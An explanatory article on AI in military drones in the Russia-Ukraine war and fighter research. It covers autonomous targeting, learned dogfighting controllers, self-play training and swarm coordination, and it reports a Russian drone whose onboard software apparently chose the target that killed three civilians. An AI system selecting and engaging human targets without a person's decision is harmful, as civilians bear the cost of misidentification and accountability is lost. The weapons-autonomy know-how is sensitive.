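# AI that controls military drones: learned tactics, swarms and the decision to fire

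## How a drone attack is divided between people and software

A military drone is an aircraft that flies without a pilot on board. Usually a pilot on the ground watches the drone's camera feed and steers by radio until the drone hits its target or drops an explosive on it. Since about 2023, Russia and Ukraine have been moving parts of that job into software on the drone. Press reports tend to call the result an "AI drone" whichever part has moved, so the label covers very different tasks. Holding a course between two points is an old and fairly easy problem for a computer, but picking out which lorry to destroy in a street full of lorries is much harder, and a mistake there can kill someone.

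A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft, usually with four rotors, whose pilot sees through a camera in its nose. A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead. It can circle over an area while its crew looks for a target, then dives onto it and explodes.

### One attack, stage by stage

VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes how, in 2025, a Ukrainian pilot who goes by Lipa attacked a warehouse in Borysivka, a Russian-controlled village near the border. Two other pilots had already tried with ordinary drones, but Russian jamming cut their radio links and the drones fell. Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter that can finish an attack by itself once a person has marked the target.

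Ukraine's defence ministry uses AI to choose routes for long-range drone strikes before launch, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). The planning software takes in intelligence on Russian radar, air defences and jammers and searches for the path least exposed to them.

Then the drone has to find its way, often without satellite positioning, because jammers block that too. Some drones work out their position by comparing camera images with stored maps. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, describes the method in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. But one expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that on a 200-kilometre flight an error can arise and cause the drone to endanger friendly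 troops or civilians.

The next steps are search, which determines where to look, and recognition, which identifies what is in the picture. At Borysivka, a scout drone had picked up signs that a Russian drone crew was moving into abandoned warehouses. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar division of labour for the Lancet, a loitering munition made by the Russian company ZALA Aero. A reconnaissance drone films possible targets and sends the video to a ground station, where the crew chooses one and sends its coordinates and picture to the Lancet. Software can help by flagging vehicles in the video, but the Lancet mostly carries out the crew's choice.

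Lipa's navigator, Bober, checked the camera picture against a digital map and confirmed that they had the right building. Lipa said "locked" and flipped a switch that handed the controls to the software. Those few seconds included two steps, selecting a target, which means picking out a particular one, and engaging it, which means using force against it. Permission to attack comes between the two. A system with a human *in* the loop needs a person to approve each attack, while one with a human *on* the loop can go ahead as a person watches and can stop it, which requires a working link. Irina Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, told UNN that her company uses both arrangements and that she still wants a human to make the final decision.

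After the switch, the Bumblebee dived. Close to the ground it lost all contact with its crew, but the software kept the wall in the frame and corrected heading and speed until impact. This is terminal guidance, automatic steering onto a target in the last stretch of flight, after a person or software has chosen the target. It can be very simple. The Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, follows contrast and motion in the picture once an operator has locked on. Bondar stresses that its software does not classify what it follows, so it does not distinguish a tank from a tractor.

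The last stage is the damage check. A second drone filmed the Bumblebee hitting the outer wall, and people watched the footage. They could tell that the Russians would have to move, but not whether anyone inside was hurt. A program comparing pictures from before and after the strike would not have been able to tell either.

Under the common definitions, Lipa's drone was a semi-autonomous weapon system, meaning one that engages only targets, or kinds of target, that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The distinction depends on who selects the target, so the Bumblebee was semi-autonomous even though nobody was steering it when it exploded. Governments word their official definitions differently, but the practical difference between the two kinds of weapon is large. Anews points out that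 a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The same article notes that some autonomous weapons use no AI.

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs whom and what an army may attack, and how. A weapons review is a state's own check, before using a new weapon, that it can do so lawfully. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which they make decisions by consensus.

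### What kind of software

A single drone can carry several kinds of program. Developers who spoke to Euromaidan Press for *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* described a common design in which one model processes the video, the next picks out possible targets, and a third works out the control signals to reach them. Each model can use a different technique.

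The oldest technique is the hand-written rule, where a programmer writes out every step and the program never learns. In a simplified version of target tracking, the program stores the patch of the picture that the pilot marked, finds the most similar patch in the next picture, and turns the drone towards it. According to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, some of the terminal guidance in Ukrainian drones is a pre-programmed process of this general sort and some uses AI.

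Engineers train an image-recognition network by feeding it many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match theirs. Given a new picture, the network produces a label with a score, such as "tank, 85%". Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, showed Euromaidan Press a model that he says identifies Russian vehicles with over 80% certainty. He demonstrated it on his own computer, and the scores dropped for vehicles further back in the picture. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told the outlet that in battlefield tests, networks trained on plenty of footage of Russian tanks still regularly missed targets that human pilots spotted. Distance is part of the problem, because a target only a few pixels wide gives a network little information. Another part is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training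 and those in use. Snow can cause it, and so can disguise, such as the tyres and odd coats of paint that Russian crews have put on their aircraft.

A recognition network only produces labels. If a programmer adds one hand-written rule, such as "attack if the score for 'tank' passes 90%", the combined system selects and engages targets with no person involved. A system can therefore be fully autonomous in the legal sense even if its parts are quite crude.

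A more ambitious kind of software, the learned controller, chooses the drone's actions by rules acquired in training, not written by hand. Its central function, called the policy, uses what the drone observes to select its next action, such as a turn or a change of speed. Developers often produce a policy through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. In a simulated chase between two drones, for example, a drone might earn a point for every second it spends behind the other. Early flights are close to random, but a few happen to score, and training makes the actions that led to those scores more likely. In self-play, the opponent is a copy or an earlier version of the same controller, so each side learns to counter the other. Public accounts of the drones in Ukraine describe tracking, recognition and map-matching, but give no firm evidence that a policy trained this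 way has been used in combat there.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, would do the planning at the other end of the chain. An officer would type an aim, and the model would break it into tasks for particular drones. These models are bigger and slower than a tracker, which has to correct a dive many times a second, so they are better suited to a command post than to a small drone. Bondar finds that Russian developers are adapting foreign open-weight models (ones whose makers publish the files for anyone to run and modify) for government and military applications. These include Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, but she does not show any of them steering a drone.

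### Jamming, and the cable as a rival answer

Much of the push towards autonomy in Ukraine comes from radio jamming. A remote pilot needs to receive video and send commands, and a jammer blocks one or both. The link is often weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone drops low and hills or buildings block the signal. Even drones that talk to their crews through Starlink satellites can lose contact in a steep dive. A crew that expects to lose the link in the last seconds has to let software steer the drone during them. In *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot called Mex told Reuters that he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank, 20 kilometres away, without this kind of help. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) summarises an earlier report in which Bondar wrote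 that drones with AI guidance often need one or two attempts per target where crews otherwise need eight or nine. The word "often" leaves the overall saving uncertain, but even half of it would matter to an army short of pilots.

Terminal guidance only solves the problem if the link survives until there is a target to mark, and sometimes it fails earlier. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) cites the head of a Ukrainian drone maker, who complained in 2024 that Russian jammers stood along the front line rather than near the targets, so crews struggled to keep contact from launch onwards. A drone that relies on a person to choose the target is wasted if the link fails that early. The remaining option is to have software on board search for and choose the target as well. Russia's V2U drone seems to have moved to this approach within a few months. Examples that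 Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems for the mobile phone network. Bondar reports that those from October and November had no modem or other outside link. Jammers therefore have no control signal to block, and nobody can call the drone back.

Fibre-optic cable also protects a drone from jamming, but it leaves a person in control until impact, so nobody has to train a neural network. The drone trails a thin cable back to its crew, and the cable carries pictures and commands without interference from radio noise. A long cable adds weight, reduces the payload and shortens the flight, whereas onboard guidance like the Molniya's does not reduce range or warhead size. Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones at scale, according to The Strategist, and they were causing Ukraine serious trouble from mid-2024. After losing access to Starlink in early 2026, Russia also put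 more effort into radio mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay the signal to one another and make it harder to jam.

### From mid-2025 to late 2026

By June 2025, neither side had used AI drones at scale, according to Stepanenko, writing for the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Both had trouble with machine vision, software that stores the image of a target and follows it. They had turned instead to mass-producing fibre-optic drones, which are controlled through a cable.

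Her best-known example is the Lancet-3. Russia claimed AI features for the upgraded version in 2023, though Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* finds no confirmation beyond promotional videos and Russian media. In late January 2024, combat footage appeared in which a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The footage does not show why, but a tracker that follows contrast can slip from one shape to its neighbour, which would look much the same. Around then, Breaking Defense reported an expert analysis that neither Russia nor Ukraine had got AI target tracking to work well enough for war. More than a year later, a Ukrainian manufacturer still called the technology "raw". He said it worked tolerably on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but on FPV drones it had trouble with moving targets,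 and the cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

That picture soon became outdated, at least for terminal guidance. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that Ukraine's FPV drones began to get AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, followed in 2026 by fixed-wing drones that hunt supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya now has basic AI functions as standard, and cites reports of some 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the much more expensive Lancet. The Lancet may have changed less than its maker, ZALA Aero, suggests. The company has credited it with hitting fast naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the video looked like a human pilot's.

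Whether software now also chooses the targets is more contested. Drones under full human control were still a large share of the total in early 2026 and caused most of the casualties, VTC News reports, and Zhluktenko said that August that people still chose the targets for Ukraine's drones. The division is less clear for some drones. The Hornet, an American-designed drone that Ukraine uses against convoys, can reportedly identify targets by itself, but Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* could not establish what its AI does. The Bumblebee can now work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026).

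The experts disagree about how autonomous Russia's drones are. Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press that automatic decision-making was "still missing" on the battlefield. Bondar judges that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. She cites its lack of a radio, an onboard computer powerful enough to run recognition software, and groups of V2Us that appeared to pick targets and coordinate as a swarm (several drones that share information and divide tasks without a human steering each one). The missing radio rules out a remote pilot but doesn't show that the drone picks its own targets, because it may be flying a pre-set route to a pre-set point.

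On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times, Ukrainian investigators think an operator sent the drone towards the station and software on board then picked the exact object to hit, perhaps the propane tanks. The drone had no antenna for an operator's signals. Its computer was unencrypted, and the investigators say they could tell from its code which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack. A drone expert quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* called the drone a pre-programmed tool, trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects. That sounds like a recognition network with a few rules attached rather than a learned controller.

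The findings come from one side in the war, and the wreckage the reporters saw came from other drones of the same type. Bondar said that if the findings hold, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Soldiers may have been killed earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers with no person in the loop, in a one-off test near Bakhmut in about 2024. Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests as of late August.

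## Controllers that learn tactics and counter-tactics

Unlike the software that seems to have guided the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, a learned controller is trained both to recognise things and to respond to them. Most of the detailed public research on these controllers is about fighter jets, usually simulated ones, but researchers are now applying the same methods to small drones.

### Learning from a score

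Lockheed Martin built a learned controller for a 2020 contest between simulated F-16s. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe how they trained it. They repeated four steps, the first three of them fifty times in every simulated second:

1. The controller received an observation, which listed the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, the damage to each, and its own fuel and thrust.
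2. Its policy turned the observation into an action: settings for the throttle and for the surfaces that roll, pitch and turn the plane.
3. The simulator worked out what happened next and returned a reward, a number that was positive if, say, the plane had its opponent in its sights.
4. Separate software collected these records and adjusted the policy's internal numbers, so that actions that had led to high rewards became more likely.

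The reward from one instant is a poor guide by itself, because a turn that earns nothing now may set up a shot several seconds later. Engineers therefore train for the *expected return*, the total reward that a policy collects in an average fight:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step of the fight. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many fights, since chance affects each one. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the largest $J$.

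The choice of $\gamma$ affects how much weight a controller gives to later rewards. Pope and colleagues used 0.99. The policies that moved the controls ran at fifty steps a second, so a reward one second away counted for about 61% of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1%. A selector chose among three of these policies ten times a second. Because it took fewer steps per second, a reward ten seconds away still counted for about 37%. The team's full formula also includes a bonus for varied actions, so that a policy keeps trying alternatives instead of settling on the first one that works.

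A bigger difficulty was that the contest rewarded only damage. A plane did damage only while its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. An untrained controller flies more or less at random, so it may never get its opponent into that cone and never learn anything. Lockheed's team added smaller rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping. With advice from fighter pilots, they gave points for closing in on the opponent from behind and took points away for flying too low. Changing such rewards can produce quite different tactics. Two of the team's policies, trained without the reward for sitting behind the opponent, learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

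DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, warn that shaped rewards tend to encourage behaviour that nobody intended. Their laboratory, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), ran the contest and trained its own controllers with a curriculum, which started with an easy version of the task and moved to a harder one each time the controller won often enough.

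### A game of high and low

So far the opponent has been a fixed part of the environment. In a war the opponent also adapts, and a simple game illustrates the effect. An attacking drone can approach high or low, and a defender can guard only one of the two approaches. The table gives the attacker's chance of success in each case, using invented numbers.

| | Defender guards high | Defender guards low |
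|---|---|---|
| Attacker goes high | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Attacker goes low | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Suppose engineers train the attacker against a defender that always guards low. The attacker will soon learn to go high every time and succeed in 90% of its attacks. Going high is its *best response*, the strategy that does best against that opponent. If the defender then retrains, its best response is to guard high, and the attacker's success rate falls to 20%, although the attacker is flying as well as before.

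The attacker can retrain too. It switches to going low and succeeds 70% of the time, until the defender starts guarding low and cuts that to 30%. Going high then works better again, so both sides are back where they began, even though every round of training improved one side's score.

The attacker can escape the circle by mixing its approaches at random. If it goes high with probability $p$, its chance of success is

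- against a high guard: $0.2p + 0.7(1-p) = 0.7 - 0.5p$
- against a low guard: $0.9p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.6p$

Raising $p$ lowers the attacker's chance of success against a high guard and raises it against a low one, so the attacker's worst case is best when the two chances are equal. That happens at $p = 4/11$, where the chance of success is about 0.52 whatever the defender does. The same calculation for the defender gives guarding high 6 times in 11, which limits the attacker to about 0.52 however it attacks. This pair of strategies is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

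*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy's score falls below that equilibrium score when the opponent plays its best response. For an attacker that always goes high, it is 0.52 minus 0.2, or 0.32. Tossing a coin before each attack lowers it to about 0.07, and the 4-in-11 mix lowers it to zero. The attacker has to choose at random each time, because a defender could learn a fixed order such as four high attacks followed by seven low ones.

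The 4-in-11 mix protects against the worst case but does not exploit a careless defender. If the defender always guards low, the mix still succeeds only 52% of the time, whereas always going high would succeed 90% of the time. The guarantee also depends on the numbers in the table being right. If power lines that the simulator left out reduced the success rate of low approaches against a low guard to one in ten, the mix would succeed only 39% of the time against that guard. This is a small example of how a learned controller can fail outside its simulator.

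In *Decision-making of multi-UAV combat game via enhanced competitive learning pigeon-inspired optimization*, Lei and Duan (2024) build a model of how drones fly and a method for scoring their positions, then calculate a payoff table like this one for both sides. They search for a mixed-strategy equilibrium with an algorithm loosely modelled on pigeons. A real dogfight has far too many possible manoeuvres to write out in a table, which is one reason to use self-play.

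### Practising against old opponents

*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on drones that catch other drones in nets, describes the basic procedure, in which one side's policy stays frozen while the other side adapts to it, and then they swap. A well-known weakness of this plain self-play is that each policy becomes too specialised against its latest opponent and loses the ability to beat earlier ones. This is much like the cycling between attacker and defender described above.

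A method called fictitious self-play trains each side against all of the other side's past strategies, weighted by how often each one occurred. In the high-low game, if the defender had guarded high in half the rounds so far, the attacker would go high, because against an even split that has a success rate of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for going low. Each side still switches between high and low, but as the rounds accumulate, the overall proportions drift towards 4 in 11 for the attacker and 6 in 11 for the defender.

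In practice, the method wastes a lot of time on past opponents that are too weak or too strong for a controller to learn from. The net-carrying drone paper therefore describes a prioritised version that uses the same pool but picks challenging opponents more often. APL used a similar scheme in its training system, the Coliseum, which kept a store of frozen controllers and made each new one play against them. Once the new controller won often enough, the system added a copy of it to the store. The system rated every controller with Elo, the scoring system from chess, and tended to choose stronger opponents.

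Lockheed's team used thirty opponents in addition to self-play. Some followed simple scripts, and others imitated rival teams' controllers. Each opponent's share of the matches depended on recent results but had to stay between 0.2% and 11.7%.

The variety was useful because no single policy did best against everyone. Against the team's most aggressive controllers, a cautious policy averaged 28 wins and an aggressive one 19. Against the most defensive controllers, both averaged 22, so testing only against defensive opponents would not have shown a difference between them.

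Even a large pool of opponents contains only tactics that a programmer wrote or an earlier round of training discovered. A controller can beat every opponent in the pool and still lose easily to a new tactic. To estimate its exploitability, testers would have to freeze it and train a new opponent solely to beat it. Published results are mostly win counts against particular opponents, which is a weaker test.

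### Contests in simulation

The Wall Street Journal's *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes* reports that engineers at Beihang University in Beijing trained defending drones to single out the most vulnerable enemy aircraft, as hawks do with prey. They modeled the attacking drones' evasive moves on doves. In a simulated test with five drones on each side, the defenders destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds. The engineers received a patent for the work in April 2024.

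It is unclear whether the hawks learned anything. The newspaper does not name the academic paper, but *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (2023), from Beihang, closely fits the description. Its abstract describes pursuit tactics modelled on hunting hawks and equations for the attackers modelled on pigeons flying home, but does not mention trial-and-error training. A related Beihang paper, *Multi-UAV grouping confrontation game method* (2024), derives its tactics mathematically, by proving that an equilibrium exists in a continuous version of the chase. If the patented study used a similar method, the hawks that the newspaper described as "trained" were closer to being programmed.

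The 5.3-second figure also comes from one match-up, so the hawks might do better or worse against attackers that flew differently. Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University, told the Journal that the study modelled drone flight more realistically than other animal-inspired work but was a relatively minor advance. He thought the harder problem was getting such algorithms to work on real drones, which cannot yet perceive one another well enough.

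The AlphaDogfight Trials are older and much better documented. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held them in 2019 and 2020 to test whether software could learn close-range air combat. Eight teams took part, including large defence companies, small firms and a university research institute. APL supplied practice opponents of increasing difficulty. The easiest, called Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed, and the hardest had learned by self-play with no human input.

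In the finals in August 2020, a small company called Heron Systems beat Aurora by 17 kills to 2 and Lockheed by 16 to 4. Its controller then won all five fights against a human F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who had graduated from the US Air Force's weapons instructor course and flew in a virtual reality headset. DeMay and colleagues attribute the controller's success largely to fast and very accurate gun attacks as the two aircraft flew towards each other. Banger survived these early passes only in the last fight, by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight.

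Five fights are a small sample, and a pilot who normally wins 45% of the time would lose five in a row about one time in twenty. But Lockheed's controller also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0, so luck is unlikely to explain both results.

The contest's conditions probably explain more. The controllers received the opponent's exact position and movement, with no sensor noise, which DeMay and colleagues list among the contest's unrealistic features. Fortune (2020) described the simulated gun as essentially a laser beam. Under those conditions, a program that corrects its aim fifty times a second has a large advantage even without better tactics. Justin Mock, a DARPA commentator, spoke of "superhuman aiming ability" in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020), and said the trials did not settle what an AI pilot could do in future. Daniel Javorsek,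 who ran the programme, told Fortune that pilots never trust simulation and modelling alone.

Lockheed's team found that the same trained network, given the same inputs, produced slightly different outputs on different graphics chips. The differences were only about one part in a million, but the controller made fifty decisions a second, so they accumulated and in some fights turned a win into a loss. The team solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places during training.

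### Tests with real aircraft

DARPA had planned to try its controllers on small drones next, but went straight to a full-sized jet. In December 2022 four teams loaded their software into the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board. The programme manager reported no major problems, though there were some differences from the results in simulation.

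In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a real F-16 piloted by a person. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes the flights as the first such dogfight tests in the air. The two jets began with defensive and offensive set-ups and worked up to nose-to-nose encounters, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights.

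The Pentagon did not disclose who won. Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, had said in December 2023 that in DARPA's work on crewed against uncrewed fighters "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". It is unclear from the quotation whether he meant the flights or simulations. Officials emphasised that a learned controller could fly aggressively near another aircraft while keeping to safety limits, and the flights are better evidence of that than of its ability to win. DARPA continued the demonstrations in 2024.

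The Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the German defence company Helsing tested their controller, Centaur, on a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic in May and June 2025. The jet flew practice combat beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors and long-range missiles and may never see the opponent. Helsing (2025) says that Centaur used self-play reinforcement learning, controlled the jet's manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire. A safety pilot could take control at any time.

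TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) adds that the missiles were simulated and that a crewed Gripen D played the enemy on 3 June. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle. In some runs they also cut off the data from a command aircraft to see how well Centaur performed without it.

Saab announced three test flights, but Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) reports that the first two took place through a simulator. The jet may have flown all three times and faced only simulated opponents on the first two, which would fit TWZ's account, but the published descriptions do not make this clear.

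Neither company gave a score. Helsing credits Centaur with "human-level capabilities", and Marcus Wandt, a Saab test pilot and executive who flew with it, said it was no longer a given that a human pilot would win. Both have an interest in selling the system. Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice president for AI, estimated that by the third flight Centaur had gained the equivalent of about 50 pilot years of experience in simulation within a few hours. The figure is hard to interpret, since a working pilot flies only a few hundred hours a year, but it helps explain why companies train in simulation first.

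In September 2025, Helsing showed a full-scale mock-up of the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat jet that is to use Centaur. Jennings reports in *Helsing reveals CA-1 Europa autonomous UCAV* that the company wants a production model within four years.

### Research since 2025

AlphaDogfight left out much of what makes air combat difficult, such as missiles, limited ammunition and other aircraft. More recent research has added these back a few at a time. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026), a simulated F-16 starts each fight with five missiles and five countermeasures that can neutralise incoming missiles. A missile works only if the plane keeps its lock on the target after launch, so the controller has to learn when to hold back a shot and how to fly after taking one. A policy that looked only a second or two ahead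 would tend to waste its missiles.

*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by contrast, leaves out missiles because their range and guidance could make close dogfighting pointless. It trains several aircraft together, in fights that include both F-16s and the older, lighter A-4. This study also used simulation.

*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes a free simulator for combat at longer ranges, with models of four American fighters. A policy trained in it chooses a heading, height and speed and decides when to release a weapon. Conventional control software for each type of aircraft then works the controls, so one policy can fly several types. Lockheed's policy moved the control surfaces directly. Tan works at China's Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an, a military institution, and the simulator is published openly,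 so researchers in other countries can use it too.

Researchers are also applying self-play to small drones. Besides the work on net-carrying interceptors, *AgilePE* (2026) applies it to one drone chasing another. These studies are closer in scale to the war in Ukraine than any study involving an F-16, although catching an aircraft in a net is a narrower task than deciding what to attack on the ground.

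### Before, between and during missions

Reports of drones that "learn" in combat often do not specify when the learning happens. Developers can train a controller before a battle, retrain it between missions, or let it keep learning during a mission. The strength of the evidence varies widely across these three cases.

Learning before battle is well documented, at least for test aircraft. The AlphaDogfight controllers and Centaur learned their tactics in simulation. Lockheed's low-level policies took up to a month to train, and the selector above them took up to another week. These examples do not show that an army has used such a policy in combat.

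Combat footage is also documented as training data, but mainly for recognition networks, such as the Ukrainian ones used to find Russian tanks. In June 2026, *Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company Enabled Intelligence was set to use 500,000 hours of such footage to train models for drone swarms with autonomous targeting.

Footage is less useful for learning tactics. A recording shows only what one pilot did and what followed, but reinforcement learning depends on also trying the alternatives, such as turning the other way. Developers can train a policy to imitate the pilots, or use the recordings to make a simulator's opponents more realistic. Neither quite replaces practice against an opponent that reacts. The footage is also biased, because a drone that loses its video link early leaves little to learn from.

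Retraining a tactical policy after each mission and redeploying it is harder to document. The X-62A programme looks like the closest public case. Edwards Air Force Base says that the teams made more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes across the 21 test flights. But a policy's learning is stored as numbers in a network, not as lines of code, so the figure does not show whether they retrained anything. Bordes called the ability to change and update Centaur's model one of the keys to its success, but he did not say that Helsing had retrained it on data from the flights.

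None of the accounts of AlphaDogfight, the X-62A or the Gripen describes a policy whose parameters changed in flight. A policy with fixed parameters can still appear to learn, because it can switch tactics halfway through a fight if its observations include the opponent's recent moves. But it will respond the same way the next time it observes the same moves. Learning in flight would mean trying actions with uncertain results while carrying a live weapon. It would also leave the military with a controller that differed from the one its lawyers had reviewed.

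A single attack drone has very little to learn from because it usually makes one attack and is destroyed, but a unit that launches many drones can learn much more. In the high-low game, suppose a unit has been sending its drones in high against a defender that guards low. Three failures in a row would happen one time in a thousand if the defender were still guarding low, but about half the time if it had started guarding high. A unit that keeps count would therefore have good reason to suspect a change after three failures, and could send the fourth drone in low.

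## How many drones act as one force

A unit that switches its attacks from high to low after three failures adapts only between launches, and a person has to count the failures. Drones already in the air can adapt to one another if they exchange information and their software can change what each one does. A swarm is a group that divides its work in this way, whether it has three drones or a thousand.

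### Telling a swarm from a crowd

A practical test is what happens to a drone's task if that drone crashes.

| | Who divides the work | What follows a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Light show | Programmers, before take-off | The drone's place stays empty |
| Many pilots, one drone each | The pilots, by talking to each other | Another pilot takes over the task |
| One operator, several drones | The operator, during the flight | The operator sends another drone |
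| Swarm | Software, during the flight | The software gives the task to another drone |

Drone light shows cause a lot of the confusion about swarms. Robert Tollast, a researcher on land warfare, notes in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a July 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that people sometimes picture a Chinese swarm attack on Taiwan based on shows that are entirely pre-programmed. Russia's raids with hundreds of Shaheds, long-range drones that explode on impact, cause similar confusion. Artem Veselov calls these raids large salvos in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026). He writes that the drones generally follow assigned routes, and he knows of no public evidence that they redistribute targets after losses.

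A salvo can still do great damage. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, 117 small drones took off from trucks parked near Russian air bases and attacked bombers. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains that the drones did not need to communicate because each had its own target. Veselov credits the attack's success to eighteen months of planning.

Tollast thinks "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" best describes current technology. Software does the routine flying, so one person can direct several drones, but that person still assigns the tasks. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes one such system, which carries supplies to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones fly there without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between drones with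 a click and flies by hand only in the final minutes. The ministry says one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of adopting the system.

The boundary is blurry because software can take over the division of work gradually. MIT's *2ADS Autonomous Drone Swarms* defines a swarm loosely, as drones that collaborate on a task with minimal human intervention. Many systems that companies sell as swarms meet that definition but would only partly pass the crash test.

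### Central, leader-follower and decentralised control

Engineers have three basic ways to coordinate a group. Under central control, one computer collects reports from all the drones and sends each one its task. The computer has the most complete information, so it can calculate the best division of work. But every drone needs a working link to it, and if the computer fails, the group loses its coordination.

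Leader-follower control needs less communication. One drone navigates, and the others hold fixed positions relative to it, for example in a V. The followers can be quite simple, but they need a rule for which of them takes over if the leader crashes.

With decentralised control, each drone runs its own copy of the rules and acts on what it senses and what nearby drones transmit. The classic example is a simulated flock in which each bird keeps a little distance from its neighbours, flies in roughly the same direction as they do, and stays close to the group. Scientific American describes these three rules as the basic framework of swarm logic. The flock stays together if any one bird is lost. But the rules only keep the group together. Drones that have to search different places or attack different targets also need a way to divide the work.

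Real systems often combine these methods. For instance, a central computer might divide the tasks before take-off, and the drones might reassign them among themselves once they lose contact with it.

### A search with two drones

Suppose two drones have to search two areas, A and B, and these are their flying times:

| | To area A | To area B |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Drone 2 | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |

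A simple program might assign the shortest trip first. It sends drone 1 to area A, which takes 2 minutes, and leaves drone 2 with a 9-minute trip to area B, for a total of 11 minutes. If drone 1 goes to B and drone 2 to A, the total is only 6 minutes, and both searches are under way after 3 minutes instead of 9. The simple program fails because it ignores how sending drone 1 to A lengthens drone 2's trip.

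A central computer with all four flying times can find the better division by comparing the two totals. The drones can also find it themselves if each transmits a single number, the extra time it would need to fly to B instead of A. The drone with the lower number goes to B. Here that is drone 1, which needs one extra minute, while drone 2 needs six. For two drones and two areas, this rule always gives the lowest total flying time.

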